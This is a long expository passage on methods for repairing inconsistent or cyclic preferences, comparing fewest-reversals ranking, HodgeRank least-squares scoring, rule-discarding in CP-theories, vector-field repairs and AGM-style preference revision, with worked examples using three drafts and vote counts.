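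These figures combine ties caused by missing comparisons with ties caused by contradictory ones. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives every possible graph equal weight, including the graph with no arrows, which contains no contradiction but is equally close to all 120 rankings of five options. With three options, there are 64 graphs, excluding arrows from an option to itself, and only 8 have exactly one arrow between every pair. Six of those 8 are already rankings, and the other two are cycles with three closest rankings each. The 8 graphs therefore average 1.5 closest rankings, compared with 2.63 across all 64. A developer who asks about every pair should expect fewer ties than the table suggests, and fewer still if they also record vote counts.

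When rankings tie on distance, something else has to decide between them. The essay suggests treating the tied rankings as voters and applying a voting rule, but this doesn't break the tie for the three majorities. The tied rankings are the same three that the disagreeing annotators held in the earlier example, so a majority vote among them recreates the original cycle. A Borda count, which awards points by position, gives all three drafts the same score.

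### Which preferences the repair keeps

A repair that reverses few comparisons could still lose something the person was clear about. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tests for this in two ways.

The essay's first test is whether a repair preserves rankings that were already consistent. Someone might rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, but contradict themselves when comparing foods in general. Ideally, a repair would leave the rankings of fruit and of dairy alone. The test covers every subset of options that the person has ranked completely and without cycles, and to which no other option can be added without introducing a missing comparison or a cycle. A repair passes if each such subset keeps its order in at least one of the rankings the repair returns.

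Fewest-reversals repair fails. Suppose a person has made five comparisons among four options:

- P over Q
- Q over R, and R over P
- Q over S, and S over P

Suppose a person prefers P to Q, Q to both R and S, and both R and S to P, but has never compared R with S. P and Q form a consistent subset, and adding either of the other options would create a cycle or leave a pair uncompared. The preference for P over Q belongs to both cycles, so removing it breaks both, while any other solution requires two removals. The closest rankings are Q, R, S, P and Q, S, R, P, which both put Q above P. This is sensible if the comparisons contain random errors, because one mistake is a simpler explanation than two. But P over Q could equally be the judgement the person is surest of, and the repair reverses it because it belongs to both cycles. In similar examples, the repair can fail to preserve the person's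 preferences within consistent subsets of any size.

Such losses become more common as the number of options grows. The essay reports that every closest ranking preserves every consistent subset for 80.1% of five-option graphs, 79.4% of a sample of 90,927 six-option graphs and 69.3% of a sample of 1,580 seven-option graphs. The five-option figure is doubtful because the count beside it, about 7.8 million out of 33.6 million graphs, comes to only 23%. The other two percentages match their counts. These percentages can't be used to predict how often people would lose a consistent preference, because people's comparisons are not random.

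The second test concerns groups. Suppose the options divide into two groups, and the person prefers every option in the first group to every option in the second, though their preferences within each group may be inconsistent. The essay proves that every closest ranking places the whole first group above the second.

The proof shows that any other ranking could be improved. If a ranking does not put the whole better group above the worse one, then somewhere an option from the worse group stands directly above one from the better group. Swapping these two neighbours changes no other pair and makes the ranking agree with a comparison it had contradicted, so the original ranking was not the closest. The same argument works with vote counts, provided a majority favours the better group on every pair.

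If a fourth draft beats A, B and C by majority, the repair that reverses the fewest comparisons puts that draft first, no matter how it resolves the cycle among those three.

### Why no method can keep every consistent subset

A method could pass the first test by returning more rankings, so that at least one of them preserves each consistent subset. The essay shows that this quickly becomes impractical for any method.

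Imagine k separate cycles of three options each, stacked so that everything in a higher cycle beats everything in a lower one. A consistent subset can contain only two options from each cycle, because all three would bring back the contradiction. Each cycle offers three such pairs, so there are 3^k of these subsets. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons in each cycle, and so preserves at most 2^k subsets. Covering all of them takes at least

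3^k / 2^k = 1.5^k rankings.

Ten cycles, with 30 options in total, need at least 58 rankings, and fifty cycles need more than 600 million. This number grows faster than any polynomial in the number of options, so no method can preserve every consistent subset with only polynomially many rankings, or list all the required rankings in polynomial time.

The theorem's result is less severe than it sounds for most purposes, because the test counts a subset as lost if even one pair in it changes. With ten stacked cycles, the closest ranking reverses one comparison in each and keeps the other 425 out of 435, or 97.7%, but it preserves only 2^10 of the 3^10 consistent subsets, about 1.7%. The repair is therefore very mild for someone who cares about individual comparisons, but not for someone who wants entire patterns of preference kept intact.

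### Preferences stated as general rules

People often express preferences as rules that cover many cases, such as "I prefer morning flights". Removing individual arrows doesn't make sense for such rules, because one rule can produce several arrows and several rules can produce the same one. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) instead study repair by discarding whole rules. They use CP-theory, a formal language for preferences that hold only under certain conditions, or that matter more than others.

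Their main example has five statements about two abstract features. It is easier to follow if the features are how someone travels and at what time of day:

| | Statement | Comparisons it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning is better than evening, even if the means of travel changes too | Each morning trip over each evening trip |
| 2 | By train, morning is better than evening | Morning train over evening train |
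| 3 | In the evening, the train is better than the plane | Evening train over evening plane |
| 4 | At any given time, the plane is better than the train | Morning plane over morning train; evening plane over evening train |
| 5 | By any given means, evening is better than morning | Evening train over morning train; evening plane over morning plane |

Together, the statements imply nine different comparisons, which contain eight cycles. Statement 5 conflicts with statements 1 and 2, and statement 3 conflicts with statement 4. The smallest repairs discard statement 5 and either statement 3 or statement 4.

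Both repairs discard two statements. Discarding 3 and 5 removes three comparisons between trips and leaves a complete ranking: morning plane, morning train, evening plane, evening train. Discarding 4 and 5 removes four comparisons and leaves the two morning trips unranked. A repair that aims to change as few implied comparisons as possible would therefore discard 3 and 5.

Removing individual arrows allows another solution that also drops only three comparisons. It drops both comparisons from statement 5 and the plane's advantage over the train in the evening, but keeps that advantage in the morning. The resulting ranking is morning plane, morning train, evening train, evening plane. Rauer and colleagues reject repairs of this kind because no subset of the original statements produces the remaining comparisons. A traveller might well endorse this one, though, since statement 4 reads naturally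 as a general rule and statement 3 as an exception to it. Deleting whole statements cannot turn one into an exception to another, and the researchers are now working on methods that alter statements instead.

In larger problems, discarding the fewest statements and disturbing the fewest comparisons pull further apart. Rauer and colleagues generated random sets of preferences for three agents at a time. Each agent was consistent alone, but their combined preferences could conflict. In one problem with seven features, the two goals gave these results:

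| Goal | Statements discarded, out of 280 | Comparisons lost, out of 1,709 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the fewest statements | 100 | 950 |
| Lose the fewest comparisons | 171 | 593 |

This was one of the larger gaps. On average, discarding the fewest statements lost 1.3 times as many comparisons as necessary, while losing the fewest comparisons discarded 1.56 times as many statements as necessary. In CP-nets, a simpler language without statements like the first one in the travel example, the figures were 1.06 and 1.61. Rauer and colleagues conclude that discarding the fewest statements is the better compromise, especially for CP-nets. Choosing among the smallest repairs gains little. In the seven-feature problem, the repairs that discarded 100 statements lost between 926 and 973 comparisons.

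Both problems are NP-complete, but the researchers solved them exactly by considering only some of the cycles at first. Their program finds a few cycles, works out which statements to discard to break them while losing the fewest comparisons, and checks whether any cycles remain. If so, it adds those and repeats the process. Once no cycles remain, the repair must be optimal, because breaking every cycle can never lose fewer comparisons than breaking only some of them. On a nine-feature problem with about 4,000 comparisons, finding the repair that lost the fewest comparisons took at most 90 seconds, while removing individual arrows took over 10,000 seconds. This may be because discarding a single statement often breaks many similar cycles at once.

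No real person made the statements or judged the results, so the experiments measure drift only from the data. Neither goal depends on whose statements the repair discards. When three agents conflict, most of the statements deleted in the smallest repair could come from one of them. Rauer and colleagues leave fairness between agents to future work.

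## Repair by fitting scores with least squares

Least-squares repair uses how strongly the person preferred one option to another, whereas fewest-reversals repair only keeps or overturns each comparison. The least-squares method chooses scores whose differences are as close as possible to those strengths. Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced the best-known version, HodgeRank, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2011).

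Let Y(i, j) be the recorded strength of preference for option i over option j, which is negative if the person preferred j. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimise

Σ w(i, j) × [s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j)]²,

where the sum covers every pair that someone compared and w(i, j) is the number of comparisons. The expression in square brackets, with its sign reversed, is the residual, the part of the recorded strength that the scores fail to reproduce.

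### Scores for the three drafts

For drafts A, B and C, we can use the winning margins as strengths: 8 for A over B, 4 for B over C and 2 for C over A. The person judged each pair ten times, so the weights are equal. In that case each option's score is the sum of its margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options:

- A: (8 − 2) / 3 = 2
- C: (2 − 4) / 3 = −2/3
- B: (4 − 8) / 3 = −4/3

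| Pair | Recorded margin | Difference in scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 10/3 | 14/3 |
| B over C | 4 | −2/3 | 14/3 |
| C over A | 2 | −8/3 | 14/3 |

The resulting ranking is A, C, B. It contradicts two of the three majorities and 14 judgements, whereas the fewest-reversals ranking (A, B, C) contradicts one majority and 10 judgements.

The residual column shows the reason for the difference. In a cycle of three equally weighted pairs, least squares subtracts the average margin, here 14/3, from every margin. This reverses each majority whose margin is below the average. A's large margin over B raises the average above 4, so B's 7-to-3 win over C is reversed along with C's narrow win over A. If A had beaten B by only 7 to 3, the average would have been 10/3 and the ranking would have been A, B, C. Two more wins for A over B therefore drop B below C, although the votes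 between B and C are the same.

The order of B and C is only weakly supported. The best scores leave a total squared residual of about 65.3, and scores of 2 for A and −1 for both B and C leave only slightly more, 66. Anyone who uses the best scores should treat B and C as nearly tied and ignore their order.

Least squares drifts further from the data, measured by the number of judgements reversed. How far it drifts from the person depends on who made the comparisons. Someone who cares most about accuracy would endorse C, A, B. For that person, the least-squares ranking gets one pair wrong and the fewest-reversals ranking gets two wrong. Someone who dismisses C's narrow win over A would endorse A, B, C, and least squares gets one pair wrong for them too. Both repairs put A first, so an assistant that returned only the top draft would disappoint the first person either way. Giving extra weight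 to the judgements between C and A can put C first, but the weight must be more than 3 for least squares and more than 2 for fewest reversals.

### What the fit discards

The scores account for only part of the recorded strengths. Jiang and colleagues show that any set of strengths splits in exactly one way into three parts:

- **A gradient part**, which consists of differences between scores.
- **A curl part**, made up of cycles around triangles of options that the person compared with one another.
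- **A harmonic part**, made up of longer cycles that no triangle reveals.

The names come from the study of fluids and electromagnetic fields, where a similar result splits a flow into a part that runs from high to low potential and a part that circulates.

The curl of a triangle is the sum of the strengths around it, which for the drafts is 8 + 4 + 2 = 14. If scores could reproduce the strengths exactly, the sum would be zero, because the differences between scores cancel around a loop. Jiang and colleagues applied the same test to seven major currencies, using the logarithms of the exchange rates as strengths. A non-zero sum would have meant that a trader could profit by exchanging three currencies in a circle, as in the money pump, but they found no such profit.

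The harmonic part is always zero when a person has compared every pair, but it can be nonzero when comparisons are missing. Suppose someone compares four drafts in a ring, preferring P to Q, Q to R, R to S and S to P, and never compares P with R or Q with S. These preferences form a cycle even though there is no triangle to check. Whether a cycle is classed as harmonic also depends on a modelling choice. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) points out that a cycle of three counts as curl if the method treats the triangle as filled in, and as harmonic if it treats the triangle as a hole. The residual on each pair is the same in both cases.

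HodgeRank keeps the gradient part as its answer and discards the other two. The parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up to the total. For the drafts, the total squared strength is 8² + 4² + 2² = 84. The scores account for about 18.7 of this and the residual for about 65.3, or 78%.

That percentage depends partly on how we measure strength. Jiang and colleagues list several measures, including average differences in ratings, the difference between the shares preferring each option, and the logarithm of the odds, which is the scale behind the Bradley–Terry formula. With log odds, the drafts still rank A, C, B, but the discarded share falls to 69%.

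Jiang and colleagues treat a small residual as a certificate that the ranking is reliable. They tested this on Netflix ratings of six films, comparing only ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. The cyclic share was between 0.30% and 1.15%, depending on how they measured strength, but the measures disagreed about whether *Witness* or *October Sky* ranked higher. A second check divided each triangle's average curl by the score gap between two of its films. Only two triangles gave a result above 1 in size, which means the cycle outweighed the gap, and both contained that pair of films. A ranking with a small cyclic share can therefore still contain an unreliable comparison. For the drafts, the same check gives 1.4 for A and B, 1.75 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, so it flags every pair.

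If the judgements were independent and scores determined the expected margins, the sum around the drafts' triangle would average zero, with a standard deviation of a little over 5. Chance would then produce a sum at least as far from zero as 14 in only about one record in a hundred. The repair is therefore hard to defend as merely removing noise, and the cycle fits better with a person who applied different considerations to different pairs. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that cycles may be inherent in the data, since a person who judges by several criteria can produce them without making a mistake.

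The residual is also a poor guide to which judgement was at fault. In the example it is 14/3 on every pair, and it would be the same size on every pair even if a single comparison had caused the whole cycle. Least squares spreads a conflict across all the comparisons in a loop, which suits many small errors better than one large one. Jiang and colleagues suggest minimising absolute sizes instead of squares to trace longer cycles to a few comparisons.

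Discarding the cyclic part is also optional. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses the same split but keeps both parts, so the model can represent both cycles and scores.

### Speed, missing comparisons and the Borda count

The main practical advantage of least squares is speed. The scores come from solving a system of linear equations, which takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of options, whereas fewest-reversals repair is NP-hard. Separating the discarded part into curl and harmonic parts takes longer, up to the ninth power of the number of options in the worst case, but a developer who only wants scores can skip it.

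The answer is also unique, apart from a constant that can be added to every score without changing any difference. Some options may still have equal scores. If no comparisons link one group of options to another, each group has its own constant, and the method cannot compare options across groups.

Missing comparisons otherwise cause no technical difficulty, which matters for large datasets. About 99% of the possible customer ratings were missing from the Netflix data, but at least one customer had rated both films in all but 0.22% of the pairs. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes HodgeRank among its methods for ranking language models and uses differences in win rates as the strengths.

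A good fit to incomplete data can be misleading, though. Suppose the person had never compared C with A. Scores could then reproduce the other two margins with no residual, because the comparison that conflicts with them would be missing. Those scores would put A ahead of C by 8 + 4 = 12, which is more than the largest margin possible in ten comparisons. In the full record, C beat A.

When every pair has been compared equally often, HodgeRank gives the same order as the Borda count, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how far this order can differ from the fewest-reversals ranking. Each method must rank the other's first option above the other's last, but the two orders can otherwise differ arbitrarily.

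Least squares can reverse majorities even when they contain no cycle. Suppose draft D beats both A and B by 6 to 4, and A beats B by 9 to 1. The majorities agree with the ranking D, A, B. But the least-squares scores are 2 for A, 4/3 for D and −10/3 for B, so A comes first despite losing to D. This can happen because least squares repairs margins that don't add up, as well as cycles. Whether this is a fault depends on what the margins mean. If a 9-to-1 result means that A is much better than B, it is useful evidence of A's quality. If it means only that the difference was easy to see, it is little help in judging whether A is better than D.

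### Which consistent preferences survive

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tests HodgeRank on plain directed graphs by giving every arrow a strength of 1. A ranking that is already complete and consistent then keeps its order, because higher options win more comparisons. The essay instead argues that the scores recreate the original strengths exactly, which is wrong for three or more options. In the ranking X, Y, Z, every recorded strength is 1, but the scores put X twice as far above Z as above Y. The order is still preserved when all strengths are 1, but the example with draft D shows that it can change when strengths vary.

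The essay then applies the same consistent-subset test that it uses for fewest-reversals repair. For each consistent subset, it measures the share of returned rankings that preserve the subset, then averages these shares. An average of 1 means that every returned ranking preserves every consistent subset.

| Options | Average survival, least squares | Graphs in which all subsets survive, least squares | Average survival, fewest reversals |
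|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.978 | 96.5% | 0.984 |
| 5 | 0.932 | 87.5% | 0.969 |
| 6 | 0.879 | 75.8% | 0.950 |
| 7 | 0.831 | 63.9% | 0.932 |
| 10 | 0.701 | 32.6% | not tested |

Part of the decline in the third column occurs because graphs with more options contain more subsets that can be lost, about two on average with five options and about four with ten. But the average survival rate of the subsets also falls.

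The comparison with fewest-reversals repair needs care because the essay counts a tie in the least-squares results as preserving a preference in either direction. Someone who strictly preferred X to Y has still lost something if the repair gives X and Y the same score. In a cycle of three arrows of equal strength, least squares gives all three options the same score, so all three preferences count as surviving. Fewest-reversals repair returns three strict rankings, each of which keeps two of the three preferences, so the average is 2/3.

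This rule favours least squares, but least squares still has a lower average than fewest reversals from four options upwards. For four and five options, both averages cover every possible graph, so sampling cannot explain the gap. For six and seven options, the samples differ, and the least-squares tests used 65,536 graphs of each size, far more than the fewest-reversals tests used for seven options. The shares of graphs in which every subset survives are harder to compare because the five-option percentage for fewest reversals is doubtful.

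The essay conjectures that least squares passes the test of groups, always keeping a wholly better group above a wholly worse one. This held for every graph with up to five options and for random samples of graphs with up to thirteen, but the essay offers no proof. The conjecture covers only arrows of equal strength. It is false when arrows are weighted by vote margins, because a majority preferred D to each of the other two drafts and D still came second.

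### Preferences as a field of arrows

Some options vary continuously, such as combinations of wealth and security. For these, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes a proposal by Aird and Shovelain (2020), who represent a person's preferences as a vector field. The arrow at each combination points towards the change the person would most like from there, and its length shows how much they want it. If the arrows everywhere point uphill on some landscape, the height of the landscape is a utility function. If they circulate, no such landscape exists, and Aird and Shovelain propose removing the rotating part with a Helmholtz decomposition, the continuous counterpart of HodgeRank.

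For example, let x and y be someone's wealth and security relative to their present position. Suppose the strength of their desire for more wealth is 2 − y and for more security is 2 + x. They then move around a square: one unit more wealth, one more security, one less wealth, one less security. By their own preferences, the four moves are worth 2, 3, −1 and −2, so they gain 2 in total even though they end where they began.

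Over a circular region centred on the present position, the decomposition removes the rotating arrows (−y, x) and leaves (2, 2) everywhere, so the repaired person values wealth and security equally. If the region is centred four units higher in security, the same calculation leaves (−2, 2), and the repaired person would prefer less wealth. The result depends on which states the modeller includes, because the repair averages over them, much as the order of B and C depends on whether draft A is present.

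Removing local rotation may also not be enough to produce a utility function. If the set of possible states has a hole, arrows can circulate around it without rotating at any single point, as in the ring of four drafts with no triangles.

Circulation among states also may not be a contradiction. Someone who likes variety might enjoy moving from city to country and back. One answer is to define preferences over whole histories, so that a life with regular moves is itself an option. A circular preference among histories is harder to justify, but people can't easily report preferences over histories.

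### Why scores cannot express the Allais choices

Scores on sure outcomes extend to lotteries through expected utility, but they cannot record a violation of independence. To match both of the Allais choices described earlier, the preference for $2,400 over $0 would have to be both more and less than 33 times as strong as the preference for $2,500 over $2,400. This is impossible, so the contradiction is lost before any repair begins. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* considers marking such a conflict with arrows in both directions between two outcomes, but the arrows would not show which lotteries the person had preferred.

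In an earlier draft, niplav suggests drawing a vector field over the lotteries themselves, with an arrow for each combination of probabilities. This could express the Allais choices, since the arrows can point in different directions at different probabilities. Niplav proposes turning and shrinking the arrows as little as possible until they are consistent, but does not develop a method for doing this.

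Removing rotation would not be enough to repair the Allais choices. Expected utility is a weighted average of fixed utilities, so its arrows are the same at every lottery. A field without rotation only has to point uphill on some landscape, which may be curved. Because the Allais choices form no cycle, a curved landscape can fit both of them, and the repair could leave them unchanged. Forcing all the arrows to be the same would remove the contradiction. Least squares would do this by replacing every arrow with the average, and which of the two choices the repair kept would then depend on which lotteries were averaged.

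## Minimal change when a new preference must be accepted

Fewest-reversals and least-squares repair can change any comparison in a conflicting set. Revision instead starts with a coherent preference and must accept a new comparison that conflicts with it, so part of the old preference has to be given up. Revision usually follows the principle of minimal change, which is to give up no more of the old preference than the new comparison requires.

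Suppose the person with the three drafts has ranked them A, B, C, and then states firmly that C is better than A. They can no longer keep both A over B and B over C, because together these put A over C. Minimal change requires keeping one of the two but does not determine which.

### The AGM theory of belief revision

The theory behind this approach was originally about beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. This person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. They must give up at least one of the three beliefs, but logic alone does not determine which.

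AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic and two supplementary postulates for revising such a set.

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | The revised beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
| Success | The revised beliefs include the new sentence. |
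| Inclusion | They contain nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence together. |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, the person adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | The revised beliefs are consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision. |
| Superexpansion | Revising by two sentences at once yields nothing beyond what comes from revising by the first and then adding the second. |
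| Subexpansion | If the second sentence is compatible with the result of the first revision, revising by both at once also loses nothing by comparison. |

The last two postulates keep a person's choices consistent from one revision to another. The others leave those choices largely open.

Gärdenfors proposed that people should give up their least entrenched beliefs first. A belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so a scientist would normally give up a single factual claim before a law of nature. The central result is that a way of revising beliefs satisfies all eight postulates exactly when some entrenchment ordering could have produced it. Rational people therefore revise their beliefs as if they had such an ordering, even if they don't consult one.

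### From beliefs to rankings

*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) applies this theory to preferences. The old preference is a ranking without ties. The new input is one or more comparisons, which contain no cycle and need not cover every option.

Haret and Wallner protect only the direct comparisons in the old ranking, which are those between neighbours. In the ranking A, B, C, these are A over B and B over C. A over C follows from the other two, so it has no protection of its own. The procedure then works as follows:

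1. Accept the new input, together with every old comparison that is not part of a cycle with it. These old comparisons are the cycle-free part.
2. Go through the remaining direct comparisons from most to least entrenched. Add each one unless it would create a cycle.
3. If several are equally entrenched, add all of them or none.

After each addition, fill in whatever follows by transitivity.

Suppose the old ranking of drafts is A, B, C, D and the new input is C over A. A, B and C all stay above D, because none of their comparisons with D is part of a cycle. If A over B is more entrenched than B over C, the procedure adds A over B and then skips B over C, which would create a cycle. The new ranking is C, A, B, D.

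Haret and Wallner also state four postulates that do not mention this procedure. The first requires the result to be free of cycles and to consist of the new input, some of the old direct comparisons, and whatever follows from them. It covers AGM's closure, success, inclusion and consistency postulates. The second requires the result to keep the cycle-free part, so all the old comparisons survive if the new input causes no conflict.

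The third and fourth correspond to AGM's supplementary postulates. If a second input is consistent with the result of revising by the first, then revising by both at once must give the same result as revising by the first and then adding the second. So someone who resolves one conflict by keeping "A over B" and giving up "B over C" should not do the opposite in another conflict just because the input was longer.

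The third postulate also covers second inputs that do not fit, which causes a problem. Take the ranking A, B, C, D again, with A over B the most entrenched comparison and C over D the least. Revising by D over A keeps A over B and B over C, giving D, A, B, C. If the person states C over A at the same time, keeping A over B means dropping B over C. This allows C over D, giving C, D, A, B. The least entrenched comparison is kept because the extra input ruled out a stronger one. Haret and Wallner therefore apply the last two postulates only to inputs that do not interfere with each other in this way.

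With that restriction, the central result matches the one for beliefs. A revision method satisfies the four postulates exactly when the step-by-step procedure gives the same results under some entrenchment ordering of the direct comparisons, possibly with ties.

The proof reconstructs the entrenchment ordering from choices about which preferences to keep. To find out whether A over B is more entrenched than C over D, we can revise the preferences among A, B, C and D to include B over C and D over A. A over B and C over D cannot both survive, since together with the new preferences they would form a cycle, so whichever survives must be at least as entrenched as the other.

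### Revising the ranking of the three drafts

The procedure has three possible results when the ranking is A, B, C and the new comparison puts C over A. The last column compares each result with the thirty original judgements.

| More entrenched | Result | Judgements contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | C, A, B | 12 |
| B over C | B, C, A | 16 |
| Neither | C over A, with B unranked | 4, with 20 others unused |

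Once the person has confirmed C over A, we must give up either A over B or B over C. If we use vote counts as entrenchment, we keep A over B, which has nine votes, and drop B over C, which has seven. The result is C, A, B, which the person who puts accuracy first would endorse. Fewest-reversals repair used the same vote counts but returned A, B, C, because it was free to reverse C over A.

The vote counts could still mislead. Suppose the person preferred B to C because C reveals a client's name, and preferred A to B only for its style. They might have voted for C on three of the ten occasions because they overlooked the name. On reflection, they would keep B over C and endorse B, C, A. A revision guided by vote counts would return C, A, B, which gets two of the three pairs wrong. Both people accept C over A and gave the same votes, so they differ only in their entrenchment orderings.

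A tie avoids this risk, but the procedure drops both A over B and B over C, so B could then go anywhere in the ranking. That may accurately describe an undecided person, but a reward model has to give B a score, so training would settle B's place in some other way. The procedure also can't revise a partial result again, because it needs a complete ranking to start from.

### Why minimal change does not settle the choice

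Measuring distance by counting reversed pairs cannot replace the entrenchment ordering, because it can leave rankings tied. Three rankings are compatible with preferring C over A. Compared with the original ranking, A > B > C, both C > A > B and B > C > A reverse two pairs, while C > B > A reverses three, so the count rules out only the last.

Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, show that other reasonable distances leave the same tie. Suppose a distance is the same in both directions and does not depend on the options' names. Rename A as C, B as A and C as B. The ranking A, B, C becomes C, A, B, and B, C, A becomes A, B, C. Therefore

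d(ABC, BCA) = d(CAB, ABC) = d(ABC, CAB).

The argument applies to the Kendall distance and to Nishimura and Ok's choice-based distance. Only information that distinguishes one comparison from another can break the tie.

Software can supply that information without anyone intending it. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan define minimal change as removing the fewest preferences, including those that follow from others. To accept C over A, their method must remove A over C and either A over B or B over C. Both choices are minimal, but their algorithm always removes the comparisons that involve the lower-ranked option, here C. It drops B over C and returns C, A, B, and would do so even if B had beaten C ten times out of ten.

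The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of options, whereas removing several preferences at once with as little loss as possible is NP-hard. Haret and Wallner's procedure is also fast, since it only checks each direct comparison for cycles. The hard part is finding out which preferences the person holds most firmly, rather than calculating the answer, as in fewest-reversals repair.

Haret and Wallner's theorem does not supply that information either. In one example, a streaming service believes that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then says they like the comedy more than the arthouse film. If the service keeps the arthouse film above the biopic, Haret and Wallner infer that the user feels more strongly about that preference. But the service made that choice, so the ranking of preferences we can reconstruct from it is the service's,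 and it describes the user only if the service got it from them. A system could satisfy every postulate with a ranking that its user would reject.

The postulates do not guarantee a small change. Suppose someone has ranked ten drafts and then states that the last is better than the first. The nine direct comparisons between neighboring drafts now form a cycle with the new one. If all nine are equally entrenched, the procedure drops them all, which satisfies all four postulates but leaves only the new comparison out of 45 pairs. If the nine are strictly ordered by entrenchment, the procedure drops only one, and the number of pairs reversed depends on its position in the ranking. Dropping the comparison at either end reverses 9 pairs, and dropping the middle one reverses 25.

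### When the new comparison should lose

AGM assumes that the new input is always accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, since a person may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept. For preferences, the assumption makes sense when a user deliberately corrects an assistant, but less so when the input is a single click or a tired annotator's judgement.

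Several alternatives allow new input to be rejected in whole or in part. In credibility-limited revision, only inputs from a specified credible set can change the old state. In selective revision, the person may accept part of an input. For example, if they hear that C is better than both A and B, they might accept only that C is better than A. In semi-revision, the person rejects the new input unless it has more value than the old beliefs it contradicts.

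Unlike ordinary revision, semi-revision rejects C over A, because that preference has six votes, fewer than either comparison it conflicts with. The drafts stay ranked A, B, C. Which method suits a person depends on whether they stand by C over A because they put accuracy first, or regard the 6-to-4 result as wavering.

Asking the person to confirm the new comparison would easily settle this. But their answer wouldn't show which older comparison to give up, so a system designed to follow the person's preferences has to ask about that too.

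### Whether inferred comparisons deserve protection

One good reason to treat direct and inferred comparisons differently is that an inferred comparison has no support of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same point about beliefs with Abe and Bob, who both expect the Liberal Party to support a subsidy and Ms Smith, a Liberal politician, to vote for it. Abe holds each belief independently. Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy only because he thinks she will do so if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob does not.

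Haret and Wallner identify direct comparisons by their position in the ranking, which may not match the comparisons the person made. In the draft example, the person compared A with C ten times, but once they adopt the ranking A, B, C, the procedure treats A over C only as a consequence of A over B and B over C.

In an example from Alechina and colleagues, Alice ranks four fruits in the order apples, pears, oranges, bananas. She has stated five of the six comparisons herself, all except apples over bananas. She then learns about the health benefits of bananas and comes to prefer them to apples.

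Suppose pears over oranges is Alice's least entrenched direct comparison. Haret and Wallner's procedure drops it and returns oranges, bananas, apples, pears. This gives up three of the five preferences she stated: pears over oranges, apples over oranges and pears over bananas. Alice could have accepted the new preference while giving up only two, by putting either bananas first or apples last and leaving the other fruits in order. The ranking pears, bananas, apples, oranges also gives up only two, apples over pears and oranges over bananas.

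Haret and Wallner's first postulate excludes that third ranking because that ranking relies on comparisons between fruits that were not neighbours. The restriction also matters to their theorem because, if inferred comparisons could survive on their own, an input designed to force a choice between two direct comparisons might eliminate both, so the result would not show which was more entrenched. Always choosing the ranking with the fewest reversals, and breaking ties in a fixed order, would also keep the cycle-free part and treat combined inputs consistently. But this method could return pears, bananas, apples, oranges, which no entrenchment ordering of the neighbouring comparisons can produce.

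If a system records which comparisons the person made, a better rule would be to protect them wherever they fall in the ranking. Haret and Wallner suggest extending their approach to orderings of all comparisons but leave this to future work.

### Hansson's theory and the case for conservatism

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had already developed an AGM-style theory of preference change in the 1990s. He distinguished four kinds of change: gaining a preference, losing one, adding an option and removing an option. His theory is more flexible than Haret and Wallner's about the preferences a person starts with. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) explains that Hansson represents a person's state by a set of preference relations, and the person holds a preference only if every relation in the set contains it. The set can therefore represent someone who has not decided between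 two options by including relations that disagree about them. When the person accepts a new preference, they move to the most similar state that includes it, and a separate set of priorities influences which old preferences they give up.

Grüne-Yanoff compares this with a Bayesian theory by Richard Bradley, which represents preferences with numerical desirabilities. In his example, which has the same structure as the drafts example, a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one, then samples two menus and comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Bradley's theory allows any desirabilities that fit the new preference, including those that reverse all three of the diner's original comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff argues that the theory needs a principle of conservatism, under which people may keep a preference until they have good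 enough reason to drop it.

He gives three arguments for the principle. It takes effort to work out which preferences to change and then to live by the new ones, as when someone tries to give up an addiction. Preferences also preserve the results of past reasoning, even when the person has forgotten the reasons. Finally, stable preferences support a person's identity and long-term plans.

These arguments apply less strongly when an AI system revises its record of someone's preferences. Updating the record takes almost no effort, and a wrong entry does not become part of the person's identity. The argument from past reasoning applies better, since a considered judgement may reflect reasons that the system never saw. *Dynamics of Beliefs* adds that information usually takes effort to obtain, which is also true of human feedback. But neither point is a reason to keep a comparison that began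 as a mistake.

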